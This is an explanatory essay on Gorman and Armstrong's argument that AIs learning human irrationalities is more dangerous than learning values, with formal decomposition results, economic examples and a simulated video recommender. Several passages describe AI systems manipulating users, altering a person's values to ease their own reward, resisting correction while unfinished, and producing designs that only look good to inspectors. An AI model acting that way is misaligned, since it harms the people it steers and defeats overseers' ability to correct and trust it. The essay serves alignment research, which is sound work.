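# Gorman and Armstrong on algorithms that learn human values together with human irrationalities

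## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what people value

Value learning is the branch of AI safety research that tries to get a machine to work out what people want from data about them, since nobody knows how to write all of it down as code. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong argued that an AI that learns people's values will inevitably learn about their irrationalities too, and can use that information to steer people without giving them anything of value in return. They concluded that knowledge of human irrationalities is more dangerous for an AI to have than knowledge of human values, however powerful the AI. They therefore recommended that an AI learn values directly, rather than learn biases first and then deduce values from behaviour.

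Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018) that complete knowledge of how a person behaves does not settle what the person values. An AI therefore needs more than behaviour to learn a person's values, and knowledge of the person's biases looks like a good candidate.

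### Asking people and watching them

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices imply if they choose rationally. Suppose a woman tells a colleague that she wants salad, then picks cake at the canteen ten minutes later. Her statement may be misleading, because people often don't say what they really want, and she may have been trying to sound healthy. But she may also have picked the cake because the canteen put it at eye level. Small changes like that affect what people choose, even though they should be irrelevant.

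Companies face the same difficulty. Netflix at first relied on users' ratings of DVDs, a form of stated preference, and later found engagement and retention more useful for its business. Gorman and Armstrong consider this a move from one inadequate measure to another.

Inverse reinforcement learning turns the revealed-preference idea into an algorithm. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores actions, and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that the method assumes the human is approximately optimal.

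Many versions allow for noise by assuming that a person picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that large mistakes are rarer than small ones. If the woman takes the cake on nine days out of ten, such an algorithm estimates that she values cake above salad by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. Random slips would average out with more data, but people's mistakes are often systematic. If she in fact wishes for salad every day and takes cake out of habit, the estimate is wrong, and every further week of lunches makes it firmer.

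### Reward function, planner and policy

Armstrong and Mindermann wanted a framework that makes no assumption about how rational a person is, so they split the person into two parts. The reward function, R, formally represents her values by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour and contains all her rationality and bias. Applying p to R produces her policy, p(R) = π, which specifies how she would act in every situation, including situations nobody will ever observe. Her irrationality is the way her planner differs from a perfectly rational one. Any pair (p, R) that produces π is a decomposition of π, and an AI has to find the right decomposition to infer her values from her behaviour.

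Gorman and Armstrong also assume that the AI already knows π perfectly. It can therefore predict everything she will do, and everything she would do in other circumstances, so it would learn nothing from watching her further. They ask whether it can then recover R.

At least three explanations fit her choice of cake at the counter. She may want cake and choose rationally. She may want salad but reliably choose what she wants least. Or she may want neither and take the cake out of habit, as she would regardless of what she valued.

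The proofs use extreme versions of these accounts, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. The rational account pairs a greedy planner, which always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she in fact does in each situation and 0 to everything else. On this reading she wanted the cake, but she also wanted to drop her fork and to miss her bus after lunch. The perverse account pairs an anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest reward, with the negative of the same reward function. This produces exactly the same behaviour, but implies that everything she does is the worst thing she could have done by her own values. The habit account uses an indifferent planner, which produces π whatever the reward function is. The reward function can therefore be zero everywhere, which would mean that she values nothing.

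The indifferent planner also proves the basic theorem that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. It does this by ignoring the reward function and always returning that policy. Her lunch is therefore compatible with wanting cake, salad, or something unrelated to food.

An AI cannot avoid this problem by playing safe. Armstrong and Mindermann showed this using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy receives under some reward function and the most that any policy could have received. Whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018) saw little novelty in this part, since an unknown planner plays much the same role as an unknown corruption of the reward, and advised focusing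 on simplicity instead.

Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves rewards somewhat ambiguous. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, does not change what is best to do. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has watched an optimal agent in enough different environments. But ambiguity from unknown irrationality may remain however many environments the observer tries. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further premise. The result has held up. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still builds on it, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a closely related result from economics.

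### Why simplicity does not help

"Anything goes" results like this are common in machine learning, and the usual remedy is Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. The hypothesis that the woman wanted to drop her fork and miss her bus sounds contrived, so a preference for simplicity might seem to rule it out.

It does not, and this is the more surprising half of the 2017 paper. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Applying p to R produces π in one short step, so no decomposition of π can be much simpler than π itself. "Do π, whatever the reward" adds only a few symbols to a program for π, and so does "give 1 to whatever π does, then take the highest-scoring action". The complexity of these degenerate pairs is therefore within a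 small constant of the minimum.

The same reasoning applies to a worse case, in which the reward function is the exact opposite of the woman's values. A thoughtful friend of hers would give a sensible decomposition of her behaviour into a planner p and a reward function R. If we put a minus sign in front of both, the signs cancel and the behaviour stays the same, while the program becomes barely longer. Since (−p, −R) is about as complex as (p, R), we cannot reliably use simplicity to distinguish her values from their opposite.

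Both proofs assume that the programming language can express the few operations involved briefly. Some assumption about the language is unavoidable, because one could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-symbol name. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketched a proof that similar results hold when complexity includes running time as well as length, though for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs they needed an extra assumption about what a planner can take as input. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but still allow hybrids, such as one describing a woman who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

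The proof shows that the absurd pairs are near the minimum, but not whether the sensible pair is there too. Armstrong and Mindermann believed that it is not, though they could only argue for this, not prove it. A sensible decomposition has to contain a great deal of detail about bias. For example, anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, to change what people will pay for something. A full account has to include the size of the effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Much of this detail also seems to depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In one classic experiment on gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, then sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, thinkers have long looked for a simple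 rule for deriving values from behaviour and have not found one.

The authors labelled this claim a conjecture. The same NeurIPS reviewer had complained that the submitted version relied on a strong and unjustified assumption at this point, and raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation.

### The missing information in bits

Gorman and Armstrong restated the problem using entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Their inequality, H(R,p) > H(π), means that there is more uncertainty about a person's values (R) and planner (p) together than about her policy (π). They credit the inequality to the earlier paper, although that paper uses program length throughout and not entropy.

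To check the inequality with small numbers, suppose an observer thinks the woman is equally likely to want cake or salad and, independently, equally likely to be rational or perverse.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Rationally | Cake |
| Salad | Perversely | Cake |
| Salad | Rationally | Salad |
| Cake | Perversely | Salad |

Each row has a probability of one quarter, so H(R,p) is 2 bits. Cake and salad each turn up half the time, so H(π) is 1 bit. Watching her choose removes one of the two bits of uncertainty. But her choice gives no evidence about what she wants, because the odds that she wants cake are even both before and after it. Once the observer has seen her choice, though, learning either of the hidden facts reveals the other. If she took cake, for example, learning that she wants salad shows that she is perverse, and learning that she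 is rational shows that she wants cake.

If the observer thinks there is only a one in ten chance that she is perverse, her planner and preference together carry about 1.47 bits, while her choice still carries 1. The observer can then be 90% confident that she wants the cake when she takes it. All of that confidence comes from the observer's prior belief about planners, and watching her at more lunches could not have provided it.

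Because p and R together fix π, H(R,p) cannot be smaller than H(π). It is strictly larger when at least two pairs that the observer considers possible lead to the same policy. If the observer is certain that the human is rational, the two perverse rows drop out and both entropies equal 1 bit. The strict inequality therefore applies to observers who have not already decided whether humans are rational. The basic theorem guarantees it for a fully agnostic observer, since every reward function has some planner that fits the policy.

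Gorman and Armstrong also need a step in the other direction, from p and π to R, because an AI that had learned a person's biases would use it to deduce her values. The step works in the table, but it can fail in general. If the indifferent planner would take the cake whatever she valued, knowing both her planner and her policy would not reveal her values. Gorman and Armstrong concede in a footnote that the step does not follow from the formal definitions, and they exclude preferences that would never affect action in any conceivable circumstance. This restriction seems mild if "conceivable" is taken literally, because a preference that never shows at the canteen might still show in what she says to a friend or how she votes on the menu. It is a much bigger restriction for an AI that knows only part of her policy.

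The symmetry of the example doesn't fully carry over either. A planner is a rule that assigns a policy to every possible reward function, so knowing her actual reward function R and her policy tells us what her planner does with R, but not what it would do with any other reward function.

### Would the argument also defeat physics?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the argument from simplicity proves too much. Physicists explain the whole sequence of events in the universe by applying laws to initial conditions, but degenerate pairs of laws and initial conditions would give the same sequence. The initial conditions might be an empty void and the only law that this exact sequence of events then happens, or the initial conditions might already contain every event and the laws do nothing. If such pairs prevent us from identifying human values, they ought to prevent us from identifying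 physical laws too, and few philosophers of science would accept that.

Kokotajlo also disputed the step from information to complexity. A decomposition does hold more information than the policy it generates, but so does any way of generating anything, and a thing's complexity is the length of the shortest way to generate it. The sensible pair might be the shortest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs all contain the policy, so they would then contain the sensible pair too and be slightly longer. Kokotajlo did not believe this hypothesis, but he objected that Armstrong and Mindermann had given no good reason to reject it.

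Armstrong agreed that the first half of the argument had much stronger formal support than the second, but he still defended the second. On physics, he replied that physicists want predictions, including predictions about situations that never arise, and that with unlimited data and computing power they would eventually finish. An AI that knows a person's entire policy can already predict what that person would do in any situation, but it still has to separate the person's values from their irrationalities.

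*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates how theories of a person's values differ from theories of physics, using a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation will ever count against the angels, but this doesn't matter, because an engineer could use either theory. Rival accounts of a person's values may also agree on every prediction, yet an AI will do very different things depending on which one it acts on. A commenter there gave the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee and would rather not. Under one theory, drinking coffee is her mistake, so the AI helps her cut down. Under another, her mistake is abstaining from heroin, because she would want it if she tried it, so the AI brings her some.

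Armstrong pointed out that a sensible decomposition can generate both the policy and a table of how far the person falls short of her own values in every situation. For the degenerate pairs, every entry in that table is the same. The sensible pair is therefore more complex than the policy unless some simple rule can extract its table from the policy, and nobody has found such a rule. Kokotajlo thought this argument assumed what it was meant to prove. Armstrong allowed that a rule might exist but counted the failure to find one as evidence against it.

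Kokotajlo seems to be right about the conjecture, which remains unproven. The sign-flipped pair is harder for him to rule out, because it is nearly as simple as the sensible pair even if the sensible pair is the simplest of all. It is hard to see why the sign-flipped pair should be the more complex of the two, since a planner that seeks high numbers and a planner that seeks low ones take about equally long to write down. If the minus signs did take ten extra bits, the standard simplicity prior would favour the sensible pair by about a thousand to one, because each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability.

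Gorman and Armstrong's 2022 argument relies mostly on the basic theorem, which doesn't involve simplicity. Their claim that preferences and irrationalities are together "strictly more complex" than policy is sound if complexity is measured as entropy and the observer is agnostic, but no one has proved it for program length.

### Normative assumptions

The missing information must come from what Armstrong and his co-authors call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as a value or a mistake. Observing behaviour cannot supply it. "People are not perverse" is one such assumption, and it resolves the ambiguity in the table above. Gorman and Armstrong compare these assumptions to labels in machine learning, because an AI cannot learn human values from unlabelled behaviour and needs at least some examples that a person has labelled.

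Gorman and Armstrong describe several kinds of assumption that help in inferring values from behaviour. Some come from people's shared understanding of other minds, such as that a red-faced person shouting insults is probably angry and that this is not a good thing. These seem so trivial that programmers may build them in without noticing when they "correct obvious errors" in the data. Others are preferences about preferences, such as that moral values outrank tastes, or that an idealised version of a person would lack her unconscious prejudices. Others cover how to extend values to situations nobody has faced before.

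*Normative assumptions*, an earlier essay by Armstrong, adds assumptions about what is irrelevant. If a buyer offers more after hearing a high random number, nearly everyone calls that a bias. If she offers more because the seller complimented her on air, Armstrong would call that perfectly rational, and he would put a private compliment somewhere in between. Her behaviour is the same in all three cases, so whether it counts as a bias depends on a judgement about which features of a situation a person may reasonably care about. That judgement depends largely on the stories people tell about themselves.

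A commenter on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a plain-language version of the theorem, thought an AI would need only a few obvious assumptions of this kind. In the commenter's example, someone picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, which is enough reason to discard the perverse reading. Armstrong agreed that a little information excludes the degenerate pairs, but he denied that this gets an AI far, because a vast number of other reward functions remain, many of them simpler than the true one. He argued that adding examples until only the true one remains amounts to writing it out by hand.

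An AI cannot solve this problem simply by asking people about their values or reading what they have written about them, because speech is behaviour too. The woman's policy already includes her telling a colleague that she wanted salad. An observer needs a normative assumption to decide whether to treat that remark as a report of her values or as just another action, as one might treat a dishonest politician's speech. Looking inside her head raises a similar problem. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who may want Bob's money or may want to flatter him by losing. Her decision to call is consistent with both. The program in her head might reveal which she wants, if one step estimates the strength of the cards and another reads Bob's manner, but only to an observer who already knows what each step means.

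In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) left open how many assumptions are needed. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough to teach an AI what "bias" and "preference" mean, and it can then use psychology papers, novels and Wikipedia as evidence about values. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are tangled together in the brain. Anchoring, for instance, is formally very close to a taste and much less like hindsight bias or racial bias. The AI's categories would then fit the labelled examples but go wrong not far beyond them. Greater intelligence would not help, because the categories themselves are not well separated.

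## The argument that knowing irrationalities is most dangerous

Normative assumptions could let an AI learn a person's values, but Gorman and Armstrong argue that the danger depends on what else it learns and in what order. They call an AI powerful if it knows how to affect the world greatly, and aligned if it aims to maximise R for all humans. An AI must know R to be aligned, but it could know R and still pursue something else.

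Gorman and Armstrong consider two kinds of AI that are not fully aligned. An AI in development is one that its programmers mean to align but whose normative assumptions are still incomplete. Programmers can't write out all these assumptions in advance, so they have to try some, let the AI learn from human behaviour, look at what it does, and revise. A constrained AI is an unaligned system with limited power. It may have restricted inputs and outputs, or only recommend videos, or be one agent among many in an economy, as companies are today.

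Their argument has five premises:

1. An AI that knows a person's policy, π, has power over that person, because it can predict their reaction to anything it does.
2. Values, planner and policy are connected, so an AI that learns R or p can work out much of π.
3. An AI in development does not fully pursue human values until its normative assumptions are complete, and if it becomes powerful before then, it may resist their completion.
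4. A constrained AI that knows only R has to offer people something they want in order to get its way, while one that knows only p has to exploit their irrationalities.
5. An AI that already knows p cannot learn R without also gaining π.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that, "everything else being equal", both kinds of AI are safest when they know as much as possible about R and as little as possible about π and p. They also consider it safer for a constrained AI to know π than p, so the worst case is a system that knows only people's irrationalities.

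### What counts as exploitation

The 2022 paper doesn't define exploitation formally, but an appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann supplies most of a definition. They wanted to separate informative adverts from manipulative ones. A person's policy covers every situation, including ones where someone manipulates or coerces her. Manipulation can therefore leave her values and her planner unchanged and move her into a situation where her usual way of choosing serves her values badly. They say that an AI's action overrides her reward function R when it puts her in a situation where her policy leads to high regret, as measured by R. Their examples range from manipulative adverts to drug injections and coercive brain surgery.

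They calculate this regret by comparing the AI's possible actions. Let V(a) be the value she can expect, by her own reward function, if the AI takes action a and she then follows her policy. The regret of a is the highest V of any action available to the AI, minus V(a).

Suppose the woman at the canteen values a salad at 5 and a slice of cake at 2, and orders from a screen that can list either one first. When salad is listed first, she orders it on eight days out of ten, for an average value of 4.4. When cake is listed first, she orders cake on nine days out of ten, for an average value of 2.3. Listing cake first therefore has a regret of 2.1, and listing salad first has a regret of zero.

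If the screen could also order for her without asking, she would get salad every day, worth 5, so listing salad first would now have a regret of 0.6. The only action without regret would be to take the choice away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this consequence. Their definition of overriding a person's values has no natural zero, so an AI also overrides them if it fails to make her perfectly rational, and a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control from her. They note that the formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

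Exploitation is narrower than overriding, because the AI must use the person's irrationalities for a goal of its own. But detecting either requires knowing R. An observer who assumed that the woman was always rational would find no regret in any of her orders, so the canteen could not learn from any amount of sales data that its screen was exploiting her.

### Predicting people and steering them

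An AI that knew someone's whole policy could search its possible actions for one that makes her do what serves its goals. Real systems have only part of this knowledge, and it isn't obvious how much each part would help them manipulate someone. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, treats modelling people as very close to manipulating them, because a good psychological model shows which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook.

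*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes experiments in which language models received information about the people they were trying to persuade, such as their initial attitude and their reasons for it. This made the models more persuasive, but larger models and further training produced much bigger gains. Knowledge about people in general may matter more than knowledge about a particular person. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a finding by Sabour and colleagues that chat agents with hidden objectives could steer users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without being told which tactics to use. The agents presumably learned these tactics in training.

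The second premise, that learning R or p reveals much of π, needs a qualification. Armstrong and Mindermann's basic theorem implies that R alone reveals nothing about π to an AI with no assumptions about planners. The more confident an AI is that people are rational, the better it can predict them from R. This is a small problem for Gorman and Armstrong, because an AI already needs some assumptions about how people act on their values to learn R from behaviour.

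If the AI knows that the woman orders whatever the screen lists first, it can predict her order without knowing what she wants, which it couldn't do if it knew only that she was rational. So an AI that knows only p can predict her best where her behaviour doesn't depend on her values. This seems to be why Gorman and Armstrong write that such a system "must" exploit irrationalities, since those are the only reactions it can reliably predict.

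### Why an unfinished AI might resist correction

An AI with incomplete normative assumptions already has a goal, and it will usually achieve that goal better if nobody changes it. Gorman and Armstrong also cite an earlier result, by Armstrong and others, that algorithms which learn their objectives while pursuing them can have an incentive to manipulate the learning. For example, if an AI were rewarded for giving the woman what she says she wants, and cake were easier to supply than salad, it would benefit from asking her when she is tired and hungry.

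Armstrong and Mindermann describe a related incentive that arises even if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that it has correctly identified the person's reward function, and gives a 1% chance to another one that is much easier to satisfy. Leaving her alone scores 0.5 under either function. Turning her into someone who pursues the easier one scores 0.499 under the likely function and 1 under the easier one, for an average of about 0.504. The AI therefore gains by changing her, even though it is nearly certain that she never wanted to be changed.

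Programmers who inspect the AI's behaviour might catch such problems, but *Thoughts on Human Models* explains why inspection is less reliable when the AI models people. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system that looks good to the people checking it. If the AI has no model of people, the design probably looks good because it is good, but an AI that has learned what people approve of may have found a design that only looks good. The same problem arises when an AI learns people's values, because the usual evidence of those values is what people approve of, and their approval reflects their mistakes.

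Resistance to correction is not inevitable. Gorman and Armstrong mention methods for preventing it but call them non-trivial to implement. The danger also depends on the AI becoming powerful too early. If the AI does become powerful too early, the premise favours giving it R early and π late. The premise counts against p only because p helps the AI work out π.

### Trade and exploitation

Economists have studied a contrast similar to the one between a system that knows values and one that knows irrationalities. Bar-Gill (2019), in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, describes two people who would benefit equally from a health club and would each go at most once a month. One wrongly believes he will go every week, so he is willing to pay more. A seller with enough market power who knows buyers' preferences can charge each of them just under what the product is worth to them, leaving them almost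 no gain. If the seller also knows their misperceptions, it can charge buyers who overestimate the product more than it is worth to them, so they lose by buying it.

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, worked through an example in which a monopolist bank sets a maintenance fee for an account and a fee for each dollar overdrawn. Some customers overdraw more than others, either because they value the convenience or because they mistime their bills. The table applies their formulas to the case where these customers are a quarter of the total.

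| Why these customers overdraw more | Can the bank identify them? | Overdraft fee per dollar | Each one's gain from the account | Bank's profit from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They value it | No | $0.50 | $5 | $5.88 |
| They value it | Yes | $0 | $0 | $11 |
| By mistake | No | $0.50 | −$1 | $5.88 |
| By mistake | Yes | $2 | −$4 | $7 |

If a bank can identify the customers who value overdrafts, it gives them free overdrafts and charges them a high maintenance fee, which they knowingly accept. Customers who overdraw by mistake won't pay a high maintenance fee, because they don't expect to overdraw so much. The bank can profit from their mistake only by raising the overdraft fee.

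Identification costs the first group $5 and the second group $3, so Gorman and Armstrong are too generous when they say that a system that knows only R must offer "a decent trade". But being free to refuse protects people much better from a system that knows their values than from one that knows their mistakes. The first group ends up no worse off than without an account, because they would refuse anything worse. The second group would have been $4 better off without one, and doesn't know it. Competition between banks would also give the first group free overdrafts at a competitive maintenance fee, but it wouldn't change the second group's overdraft fee, because customers who don't foresee a charge can't shop around to avoid it.

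Knowledge of customers' mistakes does not always reduce total welfare. Heidhues and Kőszegi give the example of mobile phone plans that charge heavily for extra minutes. Careful customers waste effort avoiding the charge. If the company knew exactly who was careful, it could drop the charge for them, and total welfare would be as high as possible, though careless customers would still pay. In another case, car dealers sell useless extras such as rust-proofing to naive buyers, and would offer the same extras whether or not they could identify those buyers beforehand. But in their models, information about who is naive never makes some people better off without making anyone worse off, whereas information about preferences sometimes does. Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, similarly conclude that algorithms that vary prices and products between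 customers generally benefit informed, rational consumers and often harm the rest.

The claim that a constrained AI is safer knowing π than knowing p is harder to justify. The woman's policy includes her response to every arrangement of the screen, so an AI that knows π can use any trick it could have found from p, and can pick the most effective one. But it will also notice when the easiest way to make a sale is to offer her something she wants, which an AI that knows only p cannot do. The AI that knows π would probably make more sales and might do less harm with each one.

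### Threats

Gorman and Armstrong don't discuss threats. A system can make threats using only knowledge of a person's values, which is a problem for their fourth premise. Suppose the woman is perfectly rational and values lunch with a friend at 4, on top of the 5 for salad or 2 for cake. The screen also controls the tables, and it won't seat them together unless she buys cake. She buys it, because cake with her friend is worth 6 to her and salad alone is worth only 5. This leaves her 3 worse off than without the threat, when she could have had salad with her friend for a total of 9.

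This example also shows a gap in the definition of overriding. In the situation the screen has created, the woman's policy has no regret, since cake with her friend is the best she can get. We can identify the threat as harmful only if we compare the screen's options, as the formula does, and find that leaving her alone would have given her 9. Bait is less clear, because a screen that advertises her favourite salad and then reveals that only cake is left uses her values but also relies on her false belief.

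*Extortion and trade negotiations*, an earlier essay by Armstrong, explains why it can be hard to tell a threat from a trade. Both sides in an ordinary negotiation threaten to walk away. The negotiation becomes extortion when carrying out the threat would leave the victim worse off than the default, which is what would have happened without any threat. People often disagree about the default. A photographer who sells an adulterous couple his pictures of them looks like a blackmailer. But if the couple had wandered into his shot of someone else, he might say he was charging for the favour of suppressing it.

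So an AI that knows only R has to offer people a fair trade only if they can refuse it and be no worse off than before. This condition roughly holds for a video recommender, since the user can close the app. It holds less well for a system that controls access to jobs or credit, and Gorman and Armstrong's category of constrained AI is broad enough to include such systems. Their best reply is probably that making effective threats takes power, which a constrained AI lacks by definition. A system that knows only p would also struggle to choose a threat, because it doesn't know what people would hate to lose.

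Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, extends this worry to outcomes worse than everyone's death. An AI with a complete description of human values can identify the worst possible outcome as well as the best. An error that reversed the sign of its goal would make it pursue the worst one, and anyone trying to extort the AI would know what to threaten. He therefore argues that an early advanced AI should carry out limited tasks and not try to learn all human values. If it learns from labelled examples, people could give death and everything worse than death the same label, so that the AI never learns to tell them apart.

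Yudkowsky's advice is nearly the opposite of Gorman and Armstrong's. The disagreement depends on whether the first powerful AI has to pursue human values as a whole. If it does, an AI with only some of those values is dangerous, and it should learn the rest quickly. If it can do useful work within narrow limits, it may not need a full description of human values, and giving it one adds a small risk of a terrible outcome. Yudkowsky grants that such outcomes are a small fraction of the possible ones and would take bad luck to reach, but he considers them bad enough to avoid even at very low probabilities.

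### The order of learning

The fifth premise follows from the definition of a planner. Since p(R) = π, an AI that knows p and then learns R can immediately compute π. An AI that learns people's biases first and their values second therefore learns what they want and gains full power over them in the same step.

But an AI that learns values first can also learn enough about irrationalities to exploit them. If it knows R and then learns π by watching the woman, it can compute her regret in every situation and list the ones in which she does worst by her own values. This doesn't give it the whole planner, but it can exploit her without the rest. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) investigates a version of this inference, in which an algorithm learns how people plan by watching them do tasks whose rewards it already knows. And if learning R also reveals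 much of π, as the second premise holds, an AI can hardly learn values without learning something about irrationalities. Gorman and Armstrong make the same point in their abstract.

They would reply that the order still matters. An AI that learns R first knows what people want while it is still weak, and its programmers can check it before it gains power. An AI that learns p first goes through a stage in which it can only exploit people. Gorman and Armstrong suggest that an algorithm may need to know most or all human preferences before anyone deploys it without restrictions.

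This is a good reply for an AI in development, because R is meant to become its goal. It is weaker for a constrained AI, which uses R only to pursue its own goal. Once such a system has also learned π, it has no reason to keep offering good trades when tricks work better. The simulated recommender in the 2022 paper behaves this way.

The fourth and fifth premises are also in some tension. Teaching R to a constrained AI that already knows p lets it offer people something they want, but also completes its knowledge of how to steer them. Ranking a system that knows only p as the worst case implies that the first effect is larger, but the premises alone don't establish this.

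### Protecting people from their own mistakes

An AI may also need to know about irrationalities to help people. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* gives the example of people who underestimate how long tasks take. An AI that knows about this bias can allow for it when working out what they want. In an article from the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher Owain Evans suggests that people will want AI systems that can reason through their decisions better than they can themselves.

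The same knowledge can help defend people against other systems. Bar-Gill proposes that regulators require sellers to tell each customer how much that customer stands to gain from a product. The man who expects to visit the health club every week would learn that he is likely to go once a month. George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, used small neural networks to analyse how a system that controls rewards can covertly steer people's choices, and developed an auditing method to detect this steering. However, Bar-Gill and colleagues expect algorithms that work for consumers to reduce but not eliminate the harm done by sellers' algorithms, because of structural asymmetries between sellers and buyers.

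From R, a helper could learn that the woman would be better off with salad, but not whether listing it first would make a difference. Gorman and Armstrong can reply that their ranking covers only AI in development and constrained AI, and only when everything else is equal. If one system knows about people's biases and is also aligned, everything else is not equal. The reply succeeds, but then the ranking doesn't show whether a finished, aligned AI should know about irrationalities.

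### Three versions of the claim

The abstract of the 2022 paper omits these qualifications and concludes that knowing irrationalities is more dangerous than knowing values "whatever the power and knowledge of the AI". *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) extends the claim to AIs "at all power and alignment levels", which would include a fully aligned one.

The broad claim is most plausible when comparing two systems, one that knows only R and one that knows only p. An AI that knows only p can't be aligned, since it doesn't know what people want. But developers will more often have to decide what a system should learn next, which depends on what it already knows and what it is trying to do. Learning about biases may do a lot of good if the AI is aligned and already knows R, while learning more about R may do harm if the AI is unaligned and can make credible threats.

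Armstrong's summary also adds a condition missing from the abstract, since it compares preferences "labelled as preferences" with biases "labelled as biases". The first label matters a great deal to an AI trying to serve people, because without it the AI might treat a habit of ordering cake as a wish for cake. An AI trying to sell cake has much less need of the second label, because once it has found that the woman orders whatever comes first, it can exploit this without learning that it is a bias.

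## The simulated video recommender

Gorman and Armstrong illustrate their ranking with a simulated constrained AI that can only recommend videos. Each day the system receives 1,000 new videos, picks one for its user, and earns a reward of 1 if she watches it to the end. She would rather spend her time well than finish videos. The company that owns the system would care more about long-term subscriptions or advertising than about one finished video.

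### How the model works

Ten numbers between 0 and 1 describe each video. Five concern preferences, such as genre, storyline and characters, and five concern irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers, listicles and inconsistent sound. Ten corresponding numbers describe how much the user enjoys each of the first five features and how susceptible she is to each of the others.

The model measures how badly a video fits her preferences by taking the difference between her number and the video's on each of the five preference features, squaring the differences and adding them up. This total is Δ_R², and the same calculation for the irrationality features gives Δ_p². She watches the whole video with probability e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²), so she is certain to finish a video that matches her on all ten features, and any mismatch makes her more likely to stop.

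Her own reward for watching a video is 10 − 100Δ_R², which depends only on her preferences. A reward of 0 represents whatever else she would have done with the time. She therefore gains from a video if Δ_R² is below 0.1, which means it can differ from her preferences by about 0.14 on a typical feature.

Gorman and Armstrong compare five recommender systems. Four are designed to get the viewer to finish videos: an ignorant one that starts with no information about her, one that is given her preferences, one that is given her irrationalities, and an omniscient one that is given both. The fifth, which they call aligned, always picks the video with the smallest Δ_R, whether or not she is likely to finish it.

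A system that still has something to learn generates 1,000 random imaginary users and gives more weight to those who fit the real user's record. Suppose one imaginary user had a 90% chance of finishing yesterday's video and another a 30% chance. If the real user finished it, the first now counts three times as much as the second. If she didn't, the second counts seven times as much as the first. The system then picks the video with the highest weighted average chance of being finished. This strategy is called greedy because the system never picks a less promising video just to learn more about her. Gorman and Armstrong ran the simulation for 150 users and averaged the results.

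### Choosing between two videos

Suppose the day's choice comes down to these two videos.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with her preferences (Δ_R²) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Mismatch with her irrationalities (Δ_p²) | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Chance that she finishes it | 52% | 70% |
| Her reward if she does | +5 | −20 |

The omniscient system picks B because she is more likely to finish it. The aligned system picks A. The system given only her irrationalities picks B, since B's tricks suit her and the system has no information that she won't enjoy it. The system given only her preferences picks A, provided the two videos' tricks would work about equally well on an average user. The ignorant system picks whichever video it estimates is closer to an average user's tastes and weaknesses.

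The system that knows her preferences switches from A to B as it learns which tricks work on her. Learning has the opposite effect on the system that knows her irrationalities. If a third video had a mismatch of 0.10 with both her preferences and her irrationalities, she would have an 82% chance of finishing it and would neither gain nor lose. The system that knows her irrationalities would at first prefer B, whose tricks suit her slightly better, but would choose the third video once it had learned her preferences.

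### Results

The omniscient system got users to finish about 77% of its videos, and the aligned one about 46%. The ignorant system started below 40% and gradually improved. The two partly informed systems came in between and did equally well.

The aligned system gave users a reward of about +3 per day, and the omniscient one about −2.4. All four systems that maximised watching left users worse off than doing something else would have. Of these, the system given users' preferences did the least harm, but it did more as it learned about their irrationalities. The system given their irrationalities did the most harm at first and less as it learned about their preferences. Both moved towards the omniscient system's −2.4, as did the ignorant one.

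These figures are consistent if a user's reward counts only on days when she finishes the video. A 77% chance of finishing implies a total mismatch of about 0.26. The model treats the two kinds of feature alike, so about half of this mismatch, 0.13, is with her preferences. Her reward for a finished video is then about −3, and 77% of that is close to the reported −2.4. If every recommendation counted, the aligned system's reward would be more than twice the reported figure. With features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting of 1,000 videos would typically have a Δ_R² of about 0.03, which gives a reward of nearly +7. The reported +3 is about 46% of that.

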